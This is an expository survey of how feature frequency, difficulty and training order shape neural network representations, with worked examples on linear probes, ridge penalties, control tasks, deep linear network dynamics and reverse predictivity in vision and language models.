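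Testing hue avoids the problem of the grid. An 18-layer ResNet's sensitivity to each hue followed that hue's frequency in ImageNet. After the researchers shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees and retrained the network, its pattern of sensitivity shifted correspondingly.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. But the shift changed each hue's usefulness along with its frequency. If a hue was both common and helpful for recognising objects in the original images, the hue that replaced it was too. The experiment therefore shows that sensitivity depends on the training data, but not that frequency alone is responsible. Lampinen and colleagues controlled what the features were used for but not the arithmetic, and no experiment has yet controlled both.

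### Facts in language models

In language models, researchers have instead compared prevalence with whether a linear function can approximate how the model recalls a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied relations such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. Each fact has a subject ("Miles Davis") and an object ("trumpet").

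When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it has a representation s of the subject at some middle layer and a representation o at the last layer, from which it predicts "trumpet". Between the two lie many nonlinear layers. Merullo and colleagues approximated all of them with

o ≈ Ws + b,

where a single matrix W and a single vector b have to serve for every subject in the relation. They estimated W from eight examples by averaging the rates at which each component of o changes with each component of s. This approximation is called a linear relational embedding.

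The researchers scored the approximation in two ways. Faithfulness is how often it predicts the same next word as the model. Causality is how often an edit to s, calculated from the approximation, makes the model give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" when asked about Miles Davis. They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may predict the same word for nearly every prompt, which makes high faithfulness easy to achieve.

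The researchers studied OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They could reconstruct the OLMo models' training data in order, so they analysed eight stages of training between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For these models, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they had to count over whole documents instead. They took 25 factual relations from an existing collection and dropped one because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

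A relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects occurred together. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone and the object alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Above a certain average count, relations consistently had causality scores over 0.9:

- about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B
- about 2,000 in GPT-J
- about 4,000 in OLMo-1B

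The stage of training made little difference. Relations whose average count was high enough after 41 billion tokens usually had a good linear approximation by then. The smaller model needed more examples, though three models are too few to show that size was the reason.

In these models, a high average count was a good sign that a relation would be linear, but a low count did not rule it out. Merullo and colleagues make the safer claim in their abstract, where they say that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above these counts. In their conclusion, they say that frequencies below the threshold will not produce such representations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* similarly treats the result as a boundary condition for when linear representations arise.

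### What the co-occurrence counts leave open

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining the models on altered data. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how regular they are or how many possible answers they have. Models also recall common facts more accurately. In the final OLMo-7B, causality scores and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average with five examples in the prompt. Most of the relations are therefore not functionally equivalent in the sense used for the controlled experiments. Frequency may have improved recall, which then improved linearity.

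In one exception, which is closer to what the controlled experiments found, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. The stars and constellations had occurred together just 21 times on average. The model could recall these facts in a way that the linear approximation captured poorly, so an analyst who looked only for linear relational embeddings would underestimate its accuracy on them. The opposite also happened at one stage, when the relation between foods and their countries had a causality score of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%.

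The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they do not show how many times any particular fact must appear in training. Merullo and colleagues also used a regression to estimate frequencies from the linearity scores, and tested it on held-out relations. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, much better than those of a regression that used the model's accuracy and confidence. When fitted on OLMo-7B and tested on GPT-J, it was still within a factor of ten 65% of the time. For the co-occurrence of individual pairs, however, it was barely more accurate than always predicting the average. The link between frequency and linearity is therefore better established for whole relations than for single facts.

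This result may also be specific to facts with short, definite answers. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation with causality fell to 0.42. The researchers point out that co-occurrence is a worse measure of exposure for these relations, because a writer can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history". None of these results show how much variance a common fact explains. Causality measures whether the same linear map works for many subjects, and one map could work for many subjects even if the relation accounts for very little of the activity.

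*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies the components that carry out a task in a language model, reviews several findings that language models process rare words differently from common ones. Among them, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before, copied rare tokens less reliably, although the rule for copying is the same for every token. The paper also cites Pinto and colleagues (2024), who found that weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step, disproportionately affected rare tokens, and that the overall training loss did not reveal this. If a model computes the rare version of a feature less accurately, a smaller variance share may reflect the model's errors as well as how it codes the feature.

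### Word frequency and cosine similarity

Researchers knew before these experiments that frequency affects the geometry of representations. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is a common measure of how close two words are in meaning. In older models that give each word a single vector, words of similar frequency have higher cosine similarity than their meanings justify, according to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016).

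Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, studied BERT, a transformer that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. For 5,423 pairs of sentences containing the same word, they compared the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors with human judgements of whether its meaning was the same. More frequent words tended to have lower cosine similarity, even among pairs that people had judged the same. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, while a cut-off on cosine similarity classified only 25% that way.

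The researchers then measured the space each word takes up. For each of 39,621 words, they collected ten sentences and found the smallest sphere that contained the word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also have more meanings, but frequency still helped to predict the radius after the researchers controlled for the number of dictionary senses.

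These results show that the representations of common words vary more from one context to another, but not that a network places common words farther from other words, which a longer difference vector would mean. A word that occurs in many kinds of context may need more varied representations regardless of the number of training updates.

Correcting for frequency is not straightforward. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a regression that predicted human ratings from cosine similarity, the variance explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, reports that a later method resolved the underestimation by discounting a vector's length according to the word's frequency. Such a method must also change the similarity formula, because ordinary cosine similarity ignores length.

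### Building a test set for a rare feature

A random sample may contain too few positive cases to measure a rare feature. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 inputs contains about ten, so a single error changes the hit rate (the fraction of positive cases identified correctly) by 10 percentage points. If the true hit rate is q and there are n positive cases, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). For a hit rate of 90%, the standard error is 9.5 points with 10 positive cases, 3 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 400. Finding 400 at random would take about 40,000 inputs. Searching for positive cases directly usually takes less work, as long as a similar number of negative cases is added, matched as closely as possible on length, topic and other properties.

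Having few positive cases also makes difference vectors look too long. Random variation in the two averages raises the expected squared length by

V(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where V is the total variance among inputs with the same feature value, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. For h in the 64-unit example, the true squared length is 4 and V is 17. With 10 positive and 90 negative inputs, the estimate will be about 5.9 on average. With 100 and 900 it will be about 4.2. A rare feature can therefore seem more strongly represented than it is, the opposite of the error that p(1 − p) causes. To remove this bias, an analyst can split the inputs into two halves, calculate a difference vector from each and take the inner product of the two. The random errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

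Accuracy needs to be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. This baseline is 90% for a feature present in 10% of the test inputs and 99% for one present in 1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. A network that always answers "absent" scores 50% on this measure. One that misses half of the positive cases and makes no other errors scores 75%, however common the feature is.

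As another baseline, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, gave each word a random label, drawn from the same distribution as the real labels, and trained a second probe to predict it. They subtracted this control probe's accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. Because both tasks have the same mix of labels, the subtraction removes what a probe gains from guessing the majority answer. But if only 10% of words have a feature, the control probe can score about 90% by guessing, so the difference can be at most about 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for a balanced feature. Subtracting balanced accuracies instead would put common and rare features on the same scale.

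A balanced test set does not show how reliable a probe's positive answers will be on natural data. If a probe identifies 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones, 95% of the inputs it flags on a balanced set really have the feature. This fraction falls to 67% when 10% of inputs have the feature, and to 15% when only 1% do. An analyst who plans to run the probe on natural data should also report the fraction at the natural prevalence, which they can calculate from that prevalence and the two error rates without collecting another test set.

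## Finding out what causes the imbalance

An easy feature differs from a hard one in at least two ways that could affect how much variance it explains. A network learns the easy feature sooner, and there are fewer ways to represent it. Lampinen and colleagues tested both explanations on their two-feature task, in which the easy bit explains about ten times as much variance as parity. They changed the training order to test the effect of learning a feature sooner, and changed the regression to test the effect of having several possible representations.

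### Learning order

When networks are trained on both features at once, they learn the easy one long before parity, so the basic experiment cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of learning order. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained some networks on one feature until they converged before adding the other.

Training on the easy bit first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Training on parity first narrowed the gap. In these networks, parity explained more variance at first, but once training on the easy bit began, the easy bit quickly overtook parity and ended up explaining more. Learning order therefore explains only part of the gap.

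Pretraining on parity changes which feature the network learns to output first, but it may not remove another advantage of the easy bit. Even in an untrained network, the easy bit explains more of the last hidden layer's variance than parity does. This is because a unit with random weights passes on some of the variation in every input bit, whereas no weighted sum of the bits is correlated with parity. The network therefore only has to strengthen an existing signal to output the easy bit, but has to build a new one to output parity.

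The order in which features were learned also affected transformers. Lampinen and colleagues trained them on the letter-string task one feature at a time, introducing each new feature gradually over 100 passes through the data. At the end of the encoder, the ranking of the features by variance hardly changed after the first few had been introduced. The researchers suggest that the encoder's representation was by then good enough for the later features, so learning them required little change to it. Just before the outputs, each new feature interfered with the earlier ones, and the size of the imbalance varied during training. The effects of order there seemed weaker than in the fully connected networks.

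### Several codes for one nonlinear feature

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the simplest feature that a network can compute in several different ways. One way is to check that at least one of the two bits is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only x is 1 or only y is 1. Each method needs two intermediate units:

| x, y | At least one | Not both | Only x | Only y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
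| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs of units give XOR by addition, as "at least one" plus "not both" minus 1, and as "only x" plus "only y". But the pairs discard different information. "At least one" and "not both" have the same values for 0, 1 as for 1, 0, so nothing computed from them can distinguish those two inputs. "Only x" and "only y" do distinguish them, but have the same values for 0, 0 as for 1, 1. So no function, linear or nonlinear, can convert either pair into the other.

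If the four inputs are equally common, XOR explains exactly a third of the variance in either pair. The rest comes from the difference between 0, 0 and 1, 1 in one pair, and between 0, 1 and 1, 0 in the other. There is no such choice for a linear feature such as "x is 1". Lampinen and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that all the natural ways to represent it are equivalent up to a linear transformation, where "natural" includes the ways available to the smallest two-layer network that computes the feature.

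Parity's share of the variance can shrink even further this way. The first section built four-bit parity from the sum s of the bits and three rectifier units, max(0, s − 1), max(0, s − 2) and max(0, s − 3). If all 16 strings are equally common, parity explains only 1/95 (about 1%) of the total variance of these four quantities, even though a weighted sum of them recovers it perfectly. The rest of the variance also comes from the four bits that determine parity, but the encoding regression on parity does not count it.

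The regression on all input patterns does count it. As the first section described, it replaces the value of parity with 16 indicator variables, one for each pattern of the four bits. In the example with s and the three rectifier units, it would explain 100% of the variance. For the easy bit, the two possible patterns are simply its two values, so its share stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues applied this regression to networks with both training orders, and to a range of nonlinear features from AND (all of a group of bits are 1) upwards in difficulty:

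| Training | Regression on the hard feature's value | Regression on all its input patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features at once | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Easy feature ahead by less | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

The gap disappeared only when the researchers made both changes. They conclude that the gap comes partly from the order in which the network learns the features and partly from the number of ways to represent a nonlinear feature.

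However, the regression on all patterns tends to overstate how much activity represents the hard feature. Its 16 indicators can vary in 15 independent ways: four single bits, six XORs of two bits, four parities of three bits, and the four-bit parity itself. The regression counts all of this activity towards the hard feature, whether or not the network uses it to compute parity. Even in an untrained network, which cannot yet compute parity, the patterns explain more variance than the easy bit. Some of the activity that closes the gap may therefore be left over from the random starting weights. The regression can also miss relevant activity if the network mixes the parity bits with irrelevant ones.

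### Learning speed and final variance in a linear network

Researchers can study learning order mathematically in deep linear networks. These networks have hidden layers but apply no nonlinear function, so they can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. Their training is still nonlinear, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of one hidden layer, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs can then be split into modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength s. Let a be the strength of the connection from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from there to the output pattern. For certain starting weights the modes do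 not affect one another, and each follows the equations

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The product ab is the network's response to the input pattern, and it grows until it equals s. If a and b start out equal, with a small product u₀, the time until the response is half complete is

t = (τ/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

Stronger modes are therefore learned sooner. If two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start from u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final strength after 1.3τ and the weak one after 3.5τ. At 1.3τ, the weak mode has reached only 1.4% of its final strength.

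The strong mode also ends with more variance. When training finishes, ab = s, and since a and b are equal, a² = s. If the input patterns have a variance of 1, the modes contribute variances of 3 and 1 to the hidden layer, or 75% and 25% of the total.

The network learns the strong mode first, but in this theory the learning order does not affect the final variances. If the network learned the weak mode to convergence before starting on the strong one, the strong mode would still end with a variance of 3 and the weak mode with 1. In the nonlinear networks of Lampinen and colleagues, learning order did have a lasting effect.

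Starting weights can affect the final representation even in a linear network, because a² − b² stays constant throughout training. A mode of strength 1 that starts with a much larger than b could end with a² = 3 and b² = 1/3, which would give it as much variance as the mode of strength 3. When the starting weights are small, a² − b² is negligible.

The same equations also predict how prevalence affects learning. According to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, the covariance between input and output sets the speed of learning in a deep linear network, while the variance of the input affects only the end point. Suppose a network learns to copy two centred input bits to its outputs, one present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. The covariances are 0.25 and 0.09, so the rare bit takes about 2.8 times as long to learn from equal small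 starting weights. Both responses still end at 1, and the two difference vectors end at the same length. The rare bit explains 36% as much variance as the common one, and the factor p(1 − p) accounts for all of that difference. A network can therefore learn a rare feature later and give it less variance without the delay causing the lower variance.

The theory applies less well to the gap between the easy bit and parity. Parity has no correlation with any single input bit, so its strength s is zero and a linear network never learns it. One could treat parity as a weak mode of the activity in a later hidden layer, but only by analogy. In the theory, modes do not affect one another, so it also cannot explain why the easy bit's variance grew while the networks were learning parity. The variance explained by parity's input patterns likewise grew in networks that had learned parity first and were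 then learning the easy bit, so this growth is not limited to easy features.

The loss function may also matter. Saxe and colleagues used squared error, which stops a response from growing once it reaches its target. Lampinen and colleagues used cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the outputs move further from the decision threshold, so a feature's variance can keep growing after the network classifies it perfectly.

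Saxe and colleagues found that a network with tanh units learned the modes of one task at close to the predicted times, but they warn that the match probably depends on the problem. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) draws on the same equations to study networks that learn many parity tasks at once. The order of learning can also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer with linear attention and several components called heads. From small starting weights, ordinary gradient descent learns one head at a time, but an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that also adjusts the relative size of the updates in different directions, does not. This result describes the course of learning and does not predict final variance.

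### Depth, starting weights and activation function

The design changes described earlier also provide evidence about causes, though it is weaker. The gap was larger when the starting weights were smaller, which is consistent with learning order playing a role. In the two-mode example, reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 delays the half-complete points to 2.5τ and 6.9τ, which roughly doubles the time between them.

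Depth also increased the gap, but this is harder to interpret because extra layers change the speed of learning and also give the network more places to compute intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues did not separate these effects.

The slightly smaller gap in tanh networks may come from how different types of unit respond to the structure of a task. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) varied the arrangement of inputs and labels separately in networks with one hidden layer. According to Lampinen and colleagues' summary, the outputs had more influence on the representations of tanh networks, and the inputs had more influence on those of rectifier networks. The easy bit and parity have the same kind of output and differ only in how they relate to the input, so a network whose representation follows its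 outputs more closely should treat them more equally.

### The argument from architecture

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) look for an explanation in the structure of transformers instead of their training. They argue that a transformer has to represent many features linearly because its parts exchange information through linear maps. One such map copies information between positions in the attention layers. Another, the unembedding, turns the final representation into a score for every possible next token.

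Their proof starts with a linear map, which computes a weighted sum w·h of a representation h. Suppose one such sum recovers a feature's value in every context. Then any two contexts with the same value give the same w·h, so the difference between their representations is at right angles to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

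The theorem assumes much of this conclusion, because it covers only "communicable" features, which must be recoverable by a linear map. The proof does not show that every feature a transformer uses must be communicable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a likely exception in attention layers, which choose which positions to read by multiplying representations together. This nonlinear step may use features that have no fixed direction. Fully connected layers can also combine several weighted sums nonlinearly, as a small network does to compute XOR.

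Saurez and colleagues tested whether a linear output layer leads a model to form linear representations. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same representations reached only about 20%. The model had evidently learned a solution that a linear output layer could not have decoded. In some runs, however, the numbers formed a circle in the representation, and the linear probe succeeded too. A linear output layer is therefore one reason for linear representations, but not the only one. Saurez and colleagues say their account complements that of Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear representations to next-token prediction and gradient descent.

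A second test used the direction of a word such as "France" to classify sentences that imply the word without containing it. The researchers report only the best attention head for each task, which makes the method look better. In LLaMA3-8B, the best head classified 84% of the animal sentences correctly, while the model's own text output was right almost 100% of the time. For emotions, the figures were 52% and 68%. For countries, the best head did slightly better than the text output, with 83% against 79%. The word's direction carries relevant information, but often less than the model can use.

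Even if the theorem held for every feature, it would not explain the imbalance, because it does not constrain how much variance each feature explains. In the 64-unit example, e and h each have a fixed direction from which a linear output can decode them, yet e explains nine times as much variance as h. The architecture can explain why parity becomes linearly decodable just before the outputs, but not why it still explains so little variance there.

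### Whether "bias" is the right word

"Bias" is arguably the wrong name for a difference that has real causes and real effects. Parity takes more computation than a single bit, and its intermediate steps leave different activity behind. A feature with low variance is also easier to disturb. In the 64-unit example, changing e moves the representation 6 units along u, while changing h moves it only 2 units along v. The two features are functionally equivalent when nothing disturbs the layer, but if random noise with a standard deviation of 1 were added along both directions, an output that reads the sign would get h wrong 16% of the time and e only 0.1% of the time.

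*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives this objection some theoretical support. It shows that very different representations can produce the same function in two-layer linear networks, but that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. Some differences in representation may therefore reflect an advantage that accuracy on clean data does not measure. This does not show that the gap between easy and hard features is such an advantage. If both outputs matter equally and the noise is equally strong in both directions, optimising a network for robustness would be unlikely to leave one output so much more fragile than the other.

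Lampinen and colleagues raise the objection themselves in their 2025 paper and express some sympathy with it. They reply that, whatever the differences are called, they bias an analyst's conclusions because common methods draw attention to the features with the most variance.

This reply is convincing, but it places the bias in the analyst's inference rather than in the network. A variance share of 5.6% correctly measures how much activity follows h, but it is misleading when taken as a measure of how well the network computes h or how much its outputs depend on h. The same difference in variance also helps predict how easily noise will disrupt each feature. "Representation bias" is therefore a reasonable name for the difference, as long as it does not imply that the network has made a mistake.

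### Why the causes do not yield a correction

Lampinen and colleagues could remove the gap in the small networks only by training on the hard feature first and counting every pattern of its input bits. Retraining can reveal a cause, but it can't correct a measurement of the existing network because it produces a different one. Retraining a large model is also rarely affordable.

Counting patterns also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Four bits have 16 patterns, but 20 bits have over a million. A feature that depends on ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible patterns, almost none of which will appear in any sample. In a language model, we don't even know what the features are, let alone which inputs each one depends on.

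An analyst cannot measure a correction factor in small networks and apply it to a large one, because a feature's share depends on which other features the network computes. The combination of optimiser and dropout can even reverse the gap. The order of training matters too. Two networks can give the same answers but represent parity with different strengths because one of them learned parity before its other features, so a correction based only on what a network computes cannot be right for both.

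For a feature with a few known inputs, an analyst can still use the regression on all patterns without retraining, by reporting the share of activity explained by the feature's own value alongside the share explained by all its input patterns. If the second share is much larger, much of the activity depends on the feature's inputs but does not follow its value. The analyst would need further tests to find out whether the network uses that activity to compute the feature.

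## Fitting a linear probe and reading its score

As the first section explained, a linear probe can decode a feature accurately even if the feature accounts for a small share of the variance. A low score can also be misleading, because it may result from how the analyst fitted the probe.

### From labels to a score

1. Label the inputs. The definition of the feature has to be exact, because a linear probe can succeed with one definition and fail with a slightly different one.
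2. Choose a layer and, in a transformer, a position. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for properties of single words. They took the activity at the last piece of each word and fitted separate probes at every layer.
3. Split the inputs into a training set and a test set, with near-duplicates on the same side. If a scene appears in two drawing styles, both versions belong in the same set.
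4. Centre the activity and decide whether to rescale it. The means and standard deviations should come from the training set alone.
5. Fit the weights, usually with a penalty on large ones.
6. Fit the same probe to baselines: random labels, an untrained copy of the network, and the raw input.
7. Score every probe on the test set, with R² for a quantity and balanced accuracy for a yes/no feature. Repeating the procedure with other random splits shows how much the score varies.

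The penalty in step 5 is there because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training set. Ridge regression, which Li and Subramani used for their linear probes, chooses the weights w that minimise

average squared error + λ|w|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation: they fit the probe with several values on part of the training set and keep the value that best predicts the rest.

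### When a small variance share matters

In the 64-unit example, an input sits at +3 or −3 along u, depending on the easy feature e, and at +1 or −1 along v, depending on the hard feature h. With unlimited clean data and no penalty, a probe for e recovers it with a weight of 1/3 on u, and a probe for h recovers it with a weight of 1 on v. Both probes have an R² of 1.

The squared weight for h is nine times as large as the one for e, so a penalty affects h more. If a feature puts inputs at +a or −a along its direction, ridge regression shrinks the predictions to

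a²/(a² + λ)

of their true size. With λ = 1, this is 0.9 for e and 0.5 for h. The predictions miss by 0.1 and 0.5, which gives an R² of 0.99 for e and 0.75 for h. An analyst who compared these scores might conclude that the layer encodes h less accurately. But every prediction still has the right sign, so both probes would classify every input correctly.

Noise reduces accuracy. As calculated in the previous section, noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each direction would make the sign wrong far more often for h than for e. Recordings of an artificial network contain almost no noise, but other features whose directions overlap with v can have the same effect.

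Small training sets are a third difficulty, especially for simple probes. Suppose an analyst uses the difference vector as the probe's weights and estimates it from 50 inputs with h and 50 without. By chance, e will be slightly more common in one group. Because e moves the representation so far, a gap of about 11 percentage points is enough for e to outweigh h in the probe's output. This happens in roughly a quarter of such samples and reduces the probe's accuracy on h to near 50%. A least-squares probe fitted to the same 100 inputs would be exact because it can cancel e.

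| Probe | Easy feature e | Hard feature h |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no penalty | R² 1, accuracy 100% | R² 1, accuracy 100% |
| Clean data, ridge penalty of 1 | R² 0.99, accuracy 100% | R² 0.75, accuracy 100% |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | accuracy 99.9% | accuracy 84.1% |
| Difference vector from 100 inputs | accuracy close to 100% | near chance in about a quarter of samples |

The scores in the second and third rows depend on the feature's own variance relative to the penalty or the noise along its direction, not on its share of the total variance. Adding 1,000 unrelated directions with a variance of 0.1 each would cut h's share from 5.6% to 0.8% without changing either row.

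Li and Subramani's results suggest that linear probes can work even when a layer's variance is spread very unevenly across directions. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and some units had exceptionally large activations, up to about 8,000 in one Qwen model compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Linear probes still recovered grammatical features such as tense and number with high accuracy.

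The choice of penalty can be more damaging. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt probed DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, for the positions of people and animals in computer-generated drawings. With the same fixed penalty, the probe had an R² of 0.88 on the pretrained network and 0.33 on an untrained copy. The features of untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the penalty constrained their probes much more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the untrained copy's score to 0.66 but raised the pretrained network's only to 0.91.

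Penalties from different papers are also hard to compare. Li and Subramani's formula adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors, whereas the example above uses their average. With 5,000 training inputs, a penalty of 1 in the example corresponds to 5,000 in their formula.

### Control tasks

A probe may score well because it has memorised its training examples. The random-label baseline that Wang and colleagues used, described in the section on common features, guards against this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it as a "control task". It assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

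Li and Subramani tested in this way for a word's inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, and for its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". For inflection, linear probes were over 90% accurate at most depths in five of the six languages tested, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. For the base form, accuracy on English was 80–100% in the early layers and fell with depth, but selectivity stayed near zero throughout.

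A word's spelling nearly always determines its base form, so a probe that can identify the word can do both the base-form task and the control task. If it does well at both, the identity of the word must be linearly readable. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats low selectivity as a sign that a probe may be using spurious cues, and Li and Subramani similarly attribute the high accuracy for base forms to surface correlations, but these judgements may be too harsh. Selectivity is more informative for a feature such as tense, which many different words share.

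### Why random features pass the test

A control task keeps the network and randomises the labels. It cannot show whether training had anything to do with the result, because a wide layer with random weights also admits accurate linear readouts. For the quantities that generated the input, which they call latents and which are called factors here, Kutluozen and colleagues derive from classical results that

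kK²R²/(εδ)

random features are enough to recover k factors with an average squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ. K limits the size of each random feature, and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. (R here is unrelated to the score R².) Halving the permitted error doubles the width that guarantees it, and more complicated factors need wider layers. Accurate decoding of a simple factor from a wide layer is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it.

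A probe fitted to the raw input is an equally important baseline. On the drawings of people and animals, a linear probe fitted to the images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, had an R² of 0.995, compared with 0.91 for a probe fitted to the pretrained network. The network had kept most of the information about position, but the 0.91 is not evidence that it had computed any of it.

### A stricter standard

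Kutluozen and colleagues propose a definition that a random layer should not satisfy. A representation f is a "linear world model" of some factors if

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z holds the factors, rescaled to have a variance of 1 and no correlations with one another, W is a fixed matrix, μ is the mean and ε is a residual uncorrelated with the factors. The variance of the residual may be at most σ² times the variance of Wz. If σ² is small, the factors account for nearly all the activity. In the 64-unit example, e and h together have a variance of 10 and the noise has 8, so the smallest possible σ² is 0.8.

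The researchers suggest three tests that a linear world model should pass:

- Reverse predictivity is the fraction of the variance that a linear regression on all the factors explains. It extends the variance share of the first section to several features at once. Since r independent factors can fill at most r directions, it cannot exceed the share of the r largest principal components, which the researchers call its ceiling.
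- Spectral concentration measures whether the factors drive those r leading components. For each component, the analyst finds the fraction of its variance that a linear function of the factors predicts, then averages the fractions.
- Transfer is how well a probe trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, works under another.

| Factors in the 64-unit example | Reverse predictivity | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
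|---|---|---|---|---|
| e alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| h alone | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| e and h | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The pair of features reaches 91% of its maximum reverse predictivity, which hides how little h contributes. When features vary in difficulty, reverse predictivity is therefore worth calculating for each feature as well as for the whole set.

### The simulation

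To test these measures, Kutluozen and colleagues generated points in a square, each with two factors, its horizontal and vertical position. They scrambled these positions with a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions and gave small rectifier networks only the scrambled values. They trained some networks, with or without weight decay, to predict both coordinates through a linear output, and left others at their random starting weights.

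| Network with 1,024 units | Forward R² (decoding) | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Probe scores did not distinguish the three networks, and even an untrained network allowed near-perfect decoding at a width of about 100 units. Reverse predictivity clearly distinguished them. Two principal components held 99.6% of the variance in the network trained with weight decay, compared with 25% in the untrained one. The trained network was still nonlinear, since its 2,000 test points produced nearly 2,000 different patterns of active and inactive units.

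The other two measures were less dependable at large widths. Spectral concentration in untrained networks rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024. To measure transfer, the researchers trained probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out. The widest untrained networks scored close to the trained ones.

The proposed explanation for the effect of weight decay uses the same arithmetic as the ridge penalty. An output that relies on a low-variance direction needs large weights, so penalising weights favours increasing the variance of whatever the network outputs. The result fits this explanation, but the decay applied to every layer, so it is unclear whether the output weights were responsible. The networks also only had to compute the two positions.

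### Pretrained vision models

For pretrained networks, the researchers made the drawings mentioned above, in which four people and two animals stand at known positions. Each scene comes in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The table shows results for a mid-sized DINOv3 model, an untrained copy of it and the shrunken images, averaged over the two styles.

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained | Raw pixels |
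|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | – |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 | – |

Pretraining clearly changed how the network represented position. The factors explained about eight times as much variance in the pretrained network as in the untrained copy, although the forward scores differed by a factor of only 1.4. All six pretrained transformers tested had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained copies, by 0.145 to 0.235. But the factors reached a larger fraction of their ceiling in the raw pixels than in the pretrained network, so reverse predictivity can be high because a representation stays close to its input.

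This effect was stronger on standard test sets that show a single object against a plain background. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, DINOv3 decoded the factors better than its untrained copy (an R² of 0.42 against 0.16) but had far lower reverse predictivity (0.09 against 0.61). In such images, an object's position and size account for much of the variation between pixels, and an untrained network passes it on.

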